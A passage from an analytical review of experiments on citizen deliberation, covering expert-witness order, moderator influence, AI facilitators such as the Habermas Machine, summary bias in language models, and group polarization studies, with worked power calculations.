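| Support for paying the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
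| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People learned something from the video, but it did not detectably change their opinions. The sample was large enough that the margins of error on exports and cash payments rule out video effects even half as large as those of the full program. The effects of deliberation on these two questions are also well supported, but its effect on transparency is less certain.

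Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, rather than information, produced the changes, but their design does not fully support this. People who went to Dar es Salaam spent two more days taking in information, some of it from experts, and their knowledge rose more than twice as much as that of people who only saw the video. (The working paper calls the two gains statistically indistinguishable, but its own estimates and standard errors suggest that they differ.) The experiment shows that a half-hour video does not have the same effect as the weekend, but not that talking to other citizens mattered more than questioning experts. Testing that would have required another group who questioned the experts but had no small-group discussion.

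The results do not suggest that participants generally adopted the experts' opinions. On exports, participants moved toward the position that economists favored. But economists have traditionally advised countries to save money from gas, and participants wanted to spend it both before and after the event. Participants also did not consistently follow the Tanzanian elite. In a separate survey of 124 officials, academics and others in similar positions, respondents were less keen than ordinary citizens on selling the gas. Participants could still have followed the particular experts they questioned in Dar es Salaam, and the researchers did not vary who sat on the panels.

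In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They argue that much of deliberation is internal, and that people weigh arguments while they listen. In Tanzania, by contrast, information on its own changed almost nothing.

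The two results may differ because the jurors knew they would soon have to discuss the evidence with one another, while the Tanzanians who only saw the video had no such task. Kunda's finding that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their views would predict this kind of difference. The jury is also weak evidence about whether information or discussion changes minds more. It was a single group, and jurors who had already changed their minds during the information phase had less reason to change them again in the discussion. If the jury had talked before hearing the evidence, the discussion might have had the larger effect.

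### Four experts in two orders

Researchers in Finland varied the expert hearings in an online mini-public about COVID-19 restrictions, held on 13 and 14 March 2021. They wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 261 filled in a first survey and 70 took part on both days. The participants matched the population well in gender and fairly well in age, but 64% had a high level of education, compared with 23% of Finns.

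The researchers divided the 70 into two arms of 35, which met separately and had no contact with each other. Both arms questioned the same four experts in pairs, one pair a day:

- a professor of public law and a sociologist who studied the pandemic's effects on welfare and inequality
- an epidemiologist and the doctor in charge of a Finnish city's response to the pandemic

One arm questioned the legal and social experts on Saturday and the health experts on Sunday, and the other arm met them in the opposite order. The researchers expected the health experts to make people more favorable to restrictions and the legal and social experts to make them more critical. They also expected whichever pair came first to have the stronger influence, which would be a case of path dependence.

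After a short video introducing the experts, each group of six to eight people wrote and ranked four questions. The experts had not seen the questions in advance and had about two minutes for each answer. The groups then discussed what they had heard. There were no lectures and no briefing booklet. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, after the discussion on Saturday and at the end of Sunday.

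The two pairs of experts presented the issue differently. The legal and social experts criticized strict compulsory measures and talked about basic rights and inequality. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules and treated legislation as a tool for containing the disease. Participants also asked them different questions. On Sunday, both arms asked about a possible curfew, but the arm facing the health experts asked whether it would be useful in such a sparsely populated country, while the arm facing the legal and social experts asked whether it would be unfair to people who live alone.

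Participants' opinions changed much less than their conversations did. The researchers asked whether participants agreed with three statements. Two were that the government had unnecessarily violated basic rights and that protecting the health system came first, even at great cost. Changes in agreement with these were small and could have been due to chance. The third was that clear restrictions and orders should replace recommendations. Participants who heard the health experts first moved toward binding restrictions on Saturday, then back on Sunday after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist.

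We would expect that sequence if the first pair of experts moved opinion one way and the second pair moved it back. But three statements, two arms and two days gave 12 changes to examine, and one of them could easily have looked striking by chance. A chance movement on Saturday would also tend to disappear on Sunday.

The main outcome was support for restrictions. Participants rated the acceptability of five restrictions, such as closing schools and limiting public events, from 0 to 10, and the researchers added the ratings to give a score from 0 to 50. The average score at the start was 36.2. Support rose in both arms on both days. On Saturday it rose by 0.66 points more in the arm that had heard the legal and social experts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On Sunday it rose by 0.31 points more in the other arm. Neither difference was statistically significant. The worsening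 epidemic probably caused at least some of the overall rise. A separate survey of 131 people in mid-March gave an average of 38.9.

The researchers conclude that neither the experts' fields nor the order of the hearings systematically affected opinion. They suggest that the question-and-answer format may have protected participants from such effects, because people think more critically when they choose their own questions than when they listen to a rehearsed lecture. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it because neither group heard lectures.

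### How large an effect the Finnish study could miss

Before concluding that order doesn't matter, one needs to know how large an effect this study could have found. The usual measure is the smallest detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would find statistically significant 80% of the time. For two arms of n people each, it is approximately

2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

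SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% requirement. The Finnish index had a standard deviation of 11.46 at the start, so with 35 people in each arm, the calculation is

2.8 × 11.46 × √(2/35) ≈ 7.7 points

The index adds up five ratings, so 7.7 points is about 1.5 points per restriction on the 0-to-10 scale. The whole weekend in Dallas lowered the average rating of the $15 minimum wage by 1.47 points, one of the notable opinion changes from that deliberative poll. A simple comparison of the two Finnish arms could therefore reliably detect an effect of order only if it was about that large.

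Two adjustments change this figure. First, researchers can use participants' answers to the same questions at the start to remove much of the variation between people. This multiplies the smallest detectable difference by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between participants' first and last scores. If r is 0.8, the smallest detectable difference falls from 7.7 to 4.6 points.

The other adjustment increases the difference because, as in Dallas, members of the same small group are not independent observations. If the groups have m members and the correlation between members' scores is ρ, the difference grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With seven members and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 1.26, which brings the difference back up to 5.8 points.

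The correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 are assumptions, but they give a realistic idea of the study's limits. With them, the margin of error around the final comparison would be about 4 points either way. The two arms' total changes differed by only 0.35 points, so the best estimate of the effect of order is close to zero, but a real effect of 0.8 points per restriction would also be compatible with the data. Support averaged over 7 out of 10 per restriction, so an effect of that size would not have turned the participants against restrictions, but it could have changed which side had the majority on a question where opinion was evenly divided. The study would have needed about 190 people in each arm to reliably detect an effect of half a point per restriction.

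More participants would not solve every problem. All 35 people in an arm heard their experts in the same plenary session, so a poor explanation from the epidemiologist on one of the two days could affect the whole arm. Participants in both arms also rated the experts higher on Sunday than on Saturday, whichever pair they were hearing. Perhaps the experts had learned to answer briefly, or the groups had learned to ask better questions. If whoever spoke first had a lasting advantage and whoever spoke second benefited from practice, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible effect of order.

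The topic may also have made an order effect less likely. After a year of the pandemic, participants averaged 32 out of 40 on a knowledge test about it before the event began. That average then rose by less than one point. They had also spent months hearing doctors and lawyers disagree. An order effect would be more likely with a topic like revenue-sharing, which most people in New Haven had never had reason to think about.

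### Changing the order and leaving someone out

The study tested the order of the witnesses, and every participant heard all four experts before the final survey. Even a much larger study with the same design would not have shown how the choice of witnesses affects participants' conclusions. That question is more important, because the worry about organizers is mostly about which witnesses they invite.

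A small model shows how different the two can be. Let s be the average support for restrictions at the start, h the amount by which the health experts raise it, and l the amount by which the legal and social experts lower it. If each pair has the same effect whenever people hear it, the final results are

health experts first: s + h − l

legal and social experts first: s − l + h

Suppose support starts at 36, rises by 6 points after one group of experts testifies, and falls by 5 after the legal and social experts testify. It ends at 37 whichever group goes first. The order would make no difference even if the two effects were larger or smaller. But if the organizers never invite the legal and social experts, support ends at 42. An experiment on order would correctly find no effect, although the choice of witnesses changed the result by 5 points.

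Saturday's survey provides limited evidence about the effect of omission, because each arm had heard only one pair by then. In the model, the arms should differ at that point by h + l, or 11 points in the example. The study would very probably have detected a difference that large, and it found none, but it could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points. The one visible movement on Saturday was toward binding restrictions among people who had heard only the health experts, which is the direction one would expect if leaving out the other pair mattered.

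This is a mild form of omission, though. Participants knew from the schedule that they would hear from the other experts the next day, so they had a reason to suspend judgment. They also already knew many of the missing arguments. Members of an assembly on a technical subject such as pension financing, however, may not realize that anything is missing. If the organizers do not invite the witness who talks about bricklayers, and nobody in the room has done heavy manual work, the members may never think of the problem.

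Letting members write the questions helps only partly, because they fit their questions to the experts present. In Finland, the facilitators told participants to ask about the experts' own fields, and most questions about the harmful side effects of restrictions went to the legal and social experts. If those two had been absent, some participants might have asked the epidemiologist instead, but probably fewer would have, and the epidemiologist might have had less to say.

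Organizers can measure the effect of witness order fairly easily by having half of the groups hear the witnesses in reverse and comparing the two halves. To measure the effect of omission, they would have to withhold a relevant witness from some participants until after the final survey. Many organizers would be reluctant to do that in an assembly that advises a government, because those participants would make recommendations based on worse information. A research event with no link to policy, like the Finnish one, is a better place to try it, and everyone could hear the missing witness after the survey.

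## Evidence on moderators, human and automated

Even when the organizers have invited the right witnesses, the moderator of each small group affects how much attention their evidence gets. Suppose a pensions assembly has heard about bricklayers with ruined knees, and one member wants to return to the subject in her group. The moderator can call on her at once or leave her waiting until the conversation moves on. He can treat her point as part of the question or ask the group to save it for later. When he sums up, he might report "worries about manual workers" or "general support for a later retirement age, with some exceptions." He also decides when to end the discussion, perhaps just after one side has made its best argument. Even a moderator who doesn't want to influence anyone has to make these choices when time is short.

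Moderators do many small things at once, so researchers who simply compare groups with different moderators cannot tell which of those things mattered. One solution is to give the moderators a script.

### A binding vote on coursework

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports an experiment in an introductory politics course at Yale University. The 107 students, who did not know they were in an experiment, chose their writing and exam requirements by a majority vote that was binding on the whole class. In 24 groups of four to six, they discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam.

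Graduate students moderated the groups. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned them to stay neutral or favor one of the options. Moderators who took sides read out three prepared statements, one each at the beginning, middle and end. They also nodded when students agreed and shook their heads when students disagreed.

The first choice was between three short papers and a combination of one short and one long paper. In the neutral groups, 83% voted for the three short papers and 17% for the combination. Support for each option was higher in groups where moderators argued for it, by 14 percentage points for the short papers and 20.5 points for the combination.

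The students had also stated their preferences in a confidential survey before the discussion. The last column here follows from the percentages that Spada and Vreeland report:

| Moderator's position | Students | Preferred the long paper before | Voted for the long paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| For short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| For the long paper | 32 | 4 | 12 |

Support for the short papers rose from 30 students to 33 where moderators argued for them, but it also rose by three in the neutral groups, from 31 to 34. (A few students had been undecided.) Most of the 14-point gap therefore existed before anyone spoke. When Spada and Vreeland adjust for earlier preferences, the gap shrinks to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that moderators swayed students toward the long paper is much stronger. Votes for it tripled where moderators argued for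 it, and the adjusted estimate of the effect is 23 points.

The second choice was between a cumulative final exam and a midterm followed by a final on the later material. In the neutral groups, 94% voted for the midterm option. Support for that option was about 20 points lower where moderators argued against it, and 6 points higher where they argued for it, which was the largest increase possible. This vote is slightly weaker evidence because the students had already had one discussion, sometimes with a moderator who had taken sides.

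Spada and Vreeland calculate their margins of error as if the 107 students were independent, because the groups were formed at random. But the members of each group then talked to one another and heard the same moderator. If the correlation between members' votes was 0.3, a cautious assumption, the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large. The 23-point effect would still be distinguishable from zero, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points.

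It is hard to know how much of this would apply to a citizens' assembly. Opinion on both questions was lopsided, which left little room to measure persuasion toward the popular option. Students may be easier to persuade than older people, although the evidence on age is mixed, and these students may have seen a graduate student as an expert on essays. But they understood their coursework better than most people understand pension finance, and well-informed people are usually harder to sway. The script also restrained the moderators, and some said they felt paralyzed by it. By contrast, at budget meetings that one of the two researchers attended in Porto Alegre, Brazil, moderators interrupted people and warned critics of the city government that their projects would get no money.

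The experiment also mixed endorsement with argument. Moderators who favored the long paper told students they could use the short paper as a draft for it, so they would need ideas for only one topic. A student might have changed her vote to please the moderator, or because the argument gave her a good reason she had overlooked. Only the wish to please would count as social pressure in the theory of Luskin and colleagues. To separate the two motives, some moderators would have to present the argument without taking a side.

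Spada and Vreeland also varied the speaking rules. In randomly selected groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak, and each turn had a time limit. In the vote on the writing requirement, these rules raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, almost as much as open advocacy did. They had no detectable effect on the exam vote. An effect on one vote out of two is limited evidence, but it suggests that moderators may affect a vote without expressing an opinion.

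### Moderators with opinions of their own

The United Nations Development Programme organized a national forum on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organizers picked moderators at random from a group of civil society leaders and public officials, and assigned some of them to several discussion groups. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) could therefore compare groups that had the same moderator with groups that had different ones.

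According to Spada and Vreeland's summary of the results, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups each moderator led. If 50 moderators with no influence each led three groups, they would still appear to account for about a third of the variation (49/149), because the average of three groups depends partly on chance.

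The direction of the changes is better evidence, because opinions moved toward the moderators' preferences. Humphreys and colleagues recorded those preferences a week after the event, so the groups might have persuaded the moderators instead. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the moderators would have had to be very influential and also very easily influenced.

Sandefur and colleagues found no evidence of moderator effects in Tanzania's deliberative poll. The poll had about 25 groups, so they could have missed a medium-sized effect. There is also reason to expect a smaller effect there than in São Tomé, because deliberative polls normally tell moderators to keep their opinions to themselves, and participants normally give their views in private. The São Tomé study used the responses of whole groups, which a moderator can influence more directly.

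Moderators who are neutral on the issue may still share a preference for agreement. People in unmoderated laboratory groups often become more extreme after discussion, while people in deliberative polls generally do not. Spada and Vreeland suggest that moderators may explain the difference, since professionals trained in conflict resolution probably like consensus and a pleasant atmosphere. Fishkin and other defenders of deliberative polling could reply that preventing a slide to extremes is part of a moderator's job. That is reasonable, but then a deliberative poll's moderate conclusions may depend on its moderators as well as on the arguments.

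### One program for every group

Moderators are expensive, and the organizers in Dallas had too few of them the day before the event. Software costs less and treats every group the same way, so any bias it has affects every group.

Suppose that 40 human moderators each push their group's average rating up or down by about half a point, independently of one another. The pushes mostly cancel out, and the event's average typically moves by only about 0.08 points (0.5/√40). If a single program moderates all 40 groups and pushes each of them up by half a point, the event's average also rises by half a point. Comparing the groups can't reveal this effect, because they all have the same moderator.

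Comparing them with human-moderated groups can. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, describe a Finnish deliberative poll designed for this purpose. They recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 and randomly assigned them to one of three formats:

- face-to-face discussion with human moderators
- discussion over Zoom with human moderators
- discussion on an online platform with automated moderation

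The participants discussed drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. The rest of the procedure, including briefing materials and the chance to question experts, was the same in every format. The conference abstract gives predictions, not results. The researchers expected opinions to become less polarized and more progressive, with similar changes of opinion and gains in knowledge in every format.

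With about 224 people per format, and assuming the same correlations as in the calculation for the Finnish COVID-19 study, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on a typical 0-to-10 question. The experiment could rule out a large tilt but would probably not detect one of 0.3 points. The two online formats also used different platforms, so any difference between them might come from the platform rather than the moderation.

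According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), people who used an automated moderator on Stanford's deliberative polling platform rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did, for example on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. These ratings are useful evidence about the experience, but they exclude people who didn't take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people, asked how interested respondents would be in joining sessions run by a human or by AI, and its subtitle refers to an "AI penalty." If people who distrust AI decline the invitation, automated moderation changes who takes part in the discussion.

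### The Habermas Machine

A program that runs a meeting can leave the conclusion to a private questionnaire. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published trials of a system that writes the conclusion itself. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It consists of large language models, which are programs trained on text that can write in ordinary language. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

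1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft a number of possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, and ranks the drafts for that member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group.
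5. The members rank the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements.
6. The members rank the revised statements and choose between the old winner and the new one.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. Members endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and approved of the revised statements more than the original ones. Groups were less divided afterwards. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the predicted vote in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the high endorsement.

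The trials also checked whether the statements favored the majority. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but revising them after a round of criticism gave the minority more than its share. Some people would see this as protection for minorities and others as a distortion. Participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

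High endorsement shows that members could accept a statement, but they might have accepted a different one just as readily. For example, five people might disagree about how strictly to limit police use of facial recognition. On a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban), their favorite positions are 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and each prefers the draft closest to their own position. If the drafts are at 2, 5 and 8, the draft at 5 beats both of the others. If they are at 7, 8 and 9, the draft at 7 wins in the same way. Both votes are fair, but the second produces a statement two points stricter because the model happened to write stricter drafts. Asking for many varied drafts should reduce this problem, and letting members add their own would reduce it further.

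### AI facilitators in live discussions

More recent experiments have put language models into live group chats. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that an AI facilitator can change what a group decides without making its members agree more. In their main study, 675 people in groups of three divided money among charities. Each group did this three times, each time discussing a different set of three charities for five minutes. One discussion had no facilitator, one had an AI that mainly summarized, and one had an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. The members' private answers helped determine how the researchers distributed real donations.

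Groups did not agree significantly more with a facilitator, perhaps because they already agreed so much without one. But the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizing facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the more active one. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated and formalized one member's unusual proposal. They suggest this explains the lower shares, because it could turn the proposal into a reference point for everyone else. The summarizing facilitator also wrote more than the three humans combined, averaging 186 words per discussion to their 128.

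Parisi and colleagues call this steering, but describe the analysis as exploratory. They examined 18 differences across nine charities and two facilitators, and about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women passed a much stricter threshold of 0.1%, so it is less likely to be a fluke. The explanation is more speculative, since nobody varied whether the facilitator repeated unusual proposals. It also does not require the model to prefer any charity, because amplifying whatever unusual figure someone mentioned could still change how the money was divided.

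Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive. But participation was about as unequal as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. So participants' impressions are a poor test of whether a facilitator has evened out a discussion or influenced its result.

When a task has a correct answer, influencing the result can improve it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. The AI facilitator summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and questioned hasty agreement, but it did not know which candidate was best. With the facilitator, 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) unanimously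 chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 pieces of private information about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 experiment on a similar problem, found that groups shared about 2.9 more facts with an AI facilitator than with none, and about 2.5 more than with a human one. This supports the idea that facilitators can help people pool what they know. But Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the AI also made groups much more likely to be unanimous, whether correct or not. Some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. Researchers would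 find it harder to distinguish the two on a policy question, which has no agreed correct answer.

An AI can also affect when people change their opinions without affecting their final opinions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans who discussed one of three policies in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and assumptions without offering an opinion. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

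Before the discussion, about 30% of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, the average person in each condition had moved between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and the direction did not differ between conditions. This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot designed to be neutral did not steer people.

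The discussions that followed the chatbot sessions also scored higher for quality, with better justified arguments. The language model that ran the chatbot also did the scoring. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages, but more human scoring would make the result more convincing.

### Changing the discussion and writing the conclusion

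Software that manages speaking turns or encourages quiet people can affect the conclusion only through what the members say, hear and come to think. Software that drafts the group's statement can change the reported conclusion while every member's opinion stays the same. In symbols, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the members' final opinions, and let w be the method of turning them into a report. The reported conclusion is

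w(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A tool that changes participation affects the x's, while a tool that writes the conclusion is part of w. When a deliberative poll reports the average answer to a questionnaire, w is simple arithmetic that anyone can check, but when a language model writes a summary, w includes the process that determines the summary's emphasis and wording.

Small errors in summaries do not always cancel out. Suppose a model rewrites each person's opinion before anyone adds them up, and the rewritten version expresses the opinion xᵢ + β + eᵢ. Here β is a tilt that affects every text, and eᵢ is a random error with an average of zero. The average of the rewritten opinions is then

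x̄ + β + ē

where x̄ is the true average and ē is the average error. With thousands of texts, ē almost disappears but β does not get any smaller. Researchers can estimate β by comparing original texts with their rewritten versions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 study of this kind, did so on six topics with a language model from Google's Gemma family. It also tested the model with instructions that gave it various ideological viewpoints, which is a choice an organizer could make without the participants ever knowing.

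Another way to check a summary is to ask the people it is meant to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 study, collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, had several models summarize them, and gathered 4,500 judgments of the summaries from individual points of view. Summary quality varied with the topic and the number of opinions summarized. Such judgments can reveal that a summary left someone out, but they are less helpful for assessing overall balance, because a person doesn't know how many of the other 299 people who answered the question shared her opinion.

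Organizers can test a drafting tool fairly easily by giving the same opinions to two different models and comparing the statements. To test a tool that changes participation, they need new groups of people, because a group can't repeat the same discussion with a different moderator. A facilitator that summarizes during a discussion requires both tests, because its summary may misdescribe what the members think, and some members who accept the description may then adopt the views it attributes to them.

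## Evidence on group composition and voting rules

Members of a small group hear most of their arguments from one another, so the group's conclusion may depend on who is in it. If a dozen people who all oppose a higher retirement age discuss it, they might become more opposed, or they might notice difficulties with their position and become less sure.

### Like-minded groups

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) argued that deliberation tends to move a group toward a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned. He predicted, for example, that people who already opposed a policy would leave more opposed. A single group can polarize in this sense without a rival group moving the other way. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, researchers have found the effect in hundreds of studies involving more than a dozen countries.

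One common explanation is that people want to compare well with the rest of the group, so they move toward what they think is its shared view. Another is that they hear new arguments, most of which support the side they already favor. Suppose each of five people knows two arguments for a carbon tax and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. Once they have shared everything, each knows ten in favor and five against, so the margin in favor has grown from one argument to five. All five may then support the tax more strongly, even though nobody gave in to pressure.

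In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested the prediction with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that opinions within the groups became more alike, and that even people's anonymous answers became more extreme.

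The two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so an influence that pushed everyone the same way can't explain the result. Participants also answered anonymously, so they were probably not just going along with the group in public. But the study had only 63 people, in about ten groups of six, and every group was like-minded. Without mixed groups for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from having no opponents in the group.

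Sunstein (2000) accepts that the groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize. He attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims on each issue. That fits the argument-based explanation of polarization, since the materials can supply arguments that like-minded people don't know.

Good conditions may prevent polarization even in groups whose members agree at the start. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had like-minded groups discuss immigration under deliberative rules. According to the summary in *Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025), the discussion reduced polarization. This counts against a general law that like-minded groups polarize, although the experiment differed from the one in Colorado in its topic and participants as well as its rules.

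### Money for a refugee organization

Jachimowicz and Puppe ran a laboratory experiment with 216 people, mostly students, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Each participant decided how many of ten points, worth 50 cents each, to keep and how many to give to a local organization for refugees. They first decided alone. Then they discussed the question in groups of three, in an anonymous chat of up to 15 minutes, and voted on how many points each member would keep. Finally, they decided alone again.

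The researchers called people selfish if they had kept more than six points at the start, and generous if they had kept fewer than six. They put some participants in groups of one type and others in mixed groups. The table gives the average number of points that people kept or voted to keep:

| Type of group | People | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 48 | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
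| All generous | 36 | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed | 132 | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

No type of group became more extreme. The selfish groups moved almost two points toward an even split, and the generous groups moved half a point, which could be due to chance. In the mixed groups, selfish members moved from 8.81 to 6.52 and generous members from 3.16 to 3.86.

Chance cannot explain much of the drop in the selfish groups. People selected for extreme scores often score closer to the average the next time, but these people went back up to 8.58 when they decided alone. A weakness of the study is that the researchers raised the amount they treated as fair from the planned five points to six after seeing the first decisions, so somebody who kept exactly half counted as generous.

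Jachimowicz and Puppe think people were following a norm. Arguments about fairness were the most common kind in the chats, and some selfish participants hid their initial decisions. If so, the wish for approval made these groups more moderate, although it is thought to make groups more extreme. Its effect may depend on what people think others will respect. Few people want to argue for keeping money from refugees, but someone among committed environmentalists may gain respect by taking a stronger position than the rest.

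The experiment also shows how much the reported conclusion can depend on when and how organizers ask for it. An assembly that published the selfish groups' votes would report that they wanted to keep 7.19 points, while a private poll of the same people a few minutes later would put the figure at 8.58.

### Conformity in 21 deliberative polls

In the largest study of these effects in real events, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated three quantities from the members' private answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

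Homogenization is the amount by which the members' answers become more alike. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers before and after the event,

H = s₁ − s₂

Polarization is movement of the group's average toward the nearer end of the scale. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after,

P = (m₂ − m₁) × S

where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, and so does a group that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A negative P means that the group became more moderate, or crossed to the other side.

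Domination is movement of the group's average toward the starting position of its more advantaged members:

D = (m₂ − m₁) × R

where R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. Luskin and colleagues calculated it for men, for people with above-median education, for people with above-median income, and for people with all three advantages.

If social pressure were the main cause of opinion change, all of these quantities should be well above zero on average, and positive in well over half the cases. Luskin and colleagues found the following:

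| Quantity | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These averages are tiny. Luskin and colleagues illustrate the homogenization figure with a group of 20. If two members at opposite ends each moved one-tenth of the scale toward the middle and no one else moved, H would be 0.015.

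Groups moved a good deal, shifting their position on an issue by an average of 0.092, equivalent to almost a full point on a 0-to-10 scale. They moved away from the nearer extreme (moderated) only slightly more often than toward it (polarized). Combined with the figures in the table, the average suggests that groups that moderated moved by about 0.10 and groups that polarized by about 0.08.

Luskin and colleagues also found that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other. On average, women moved 0.027 toward men's starting position and men moved 0.033 toward women's. Some of this movement would happen even if neither influenced the other. If the men in a group happen to give slightly high answers on the first survey and the women slightly low ones, the gap will tend to shrink on the second.

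The results are good evidence that people in these polls did not regularly give in to the majority or to the privileged. Luskin and colleagues also take them as a sign that participants weighed the merits. The Karlsruhe experiment weakens that inference, because groups there became more moderate without any lasting change in what their members wanted. However, most of the Karlsruhe groups voted unanimously, while the private answers from deliberative polls show far less agreement.

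The study can't measure the effect of a briefing booklet or an agenda, because every group in a poll had the same ones. Suppose a slanted booklet raises every participant's answers by 0.1 on two issues. On one issue the groups move from 0.6 to 0.7, so P is 0.1. On the other they move from 0.4 to 0.5, so P is −0.1, and average polarization is zero. Homogenization is also zero on both issues, since adding the same amount to every answer leaves the spread unchanged. The booklet would have moved opinion by a full point on a 0-to-10 scale, but neither average would show it.

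### Persuasion at randomly formed tables

When people are assigned to tables at random, some tables end up with more liberals and others with more conservatives, and researchers can use these differences to learn how people influence one another. Esterling, Fung and Lee did this in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (2019), using town hall meetings on the American federal budget. On 26 June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities spent a day reading background material, watching videos and talking at tables of about ten. The organizer, AmericaSpeaks, had recruited them through local groups and seated them at random within each town hall.

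The usual way to analyze such an event is to estimate an equation like this one:

final opinion = b₀ + b₁ × (own first opinion) + b₂ × (tablemates' average first opinion) + site + error

The site term accounts for differences between cities. Because seating was random, b₂ measures the effect of sitting with people whose average opinion was one unit higher.

Esterling and colleagues argue that this equation mixes persuasion with noise, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next even when their opinions do not. Their model uses answers to several questions to separate out the noise. It also divides persuasion into a shift in a person's general left–right position and a change of mind about one particular policy.

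They found both kinds of persuasion, in patterns that did not fit Sunstein's law. The people most likely to accept policies that went against their first leanings were those who thought their table's discussion had been well informed. Supporters of deliberation would hope for this result, but the study did not randomly assign people to well-informed discussions. Some people may have rated their discussion highly because it had changed their minds.

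The evidence also depends on the statistical model. When Esterling and colleagues estimated the usual equation, the table's make-up had a significant effect on only two of six opinions, and on none after they corrected for testing six at once. They correctly explain that noisy answers make real effects harder to detect, but readers who doubt the more complicated model will find the case for persuasion much weaker.

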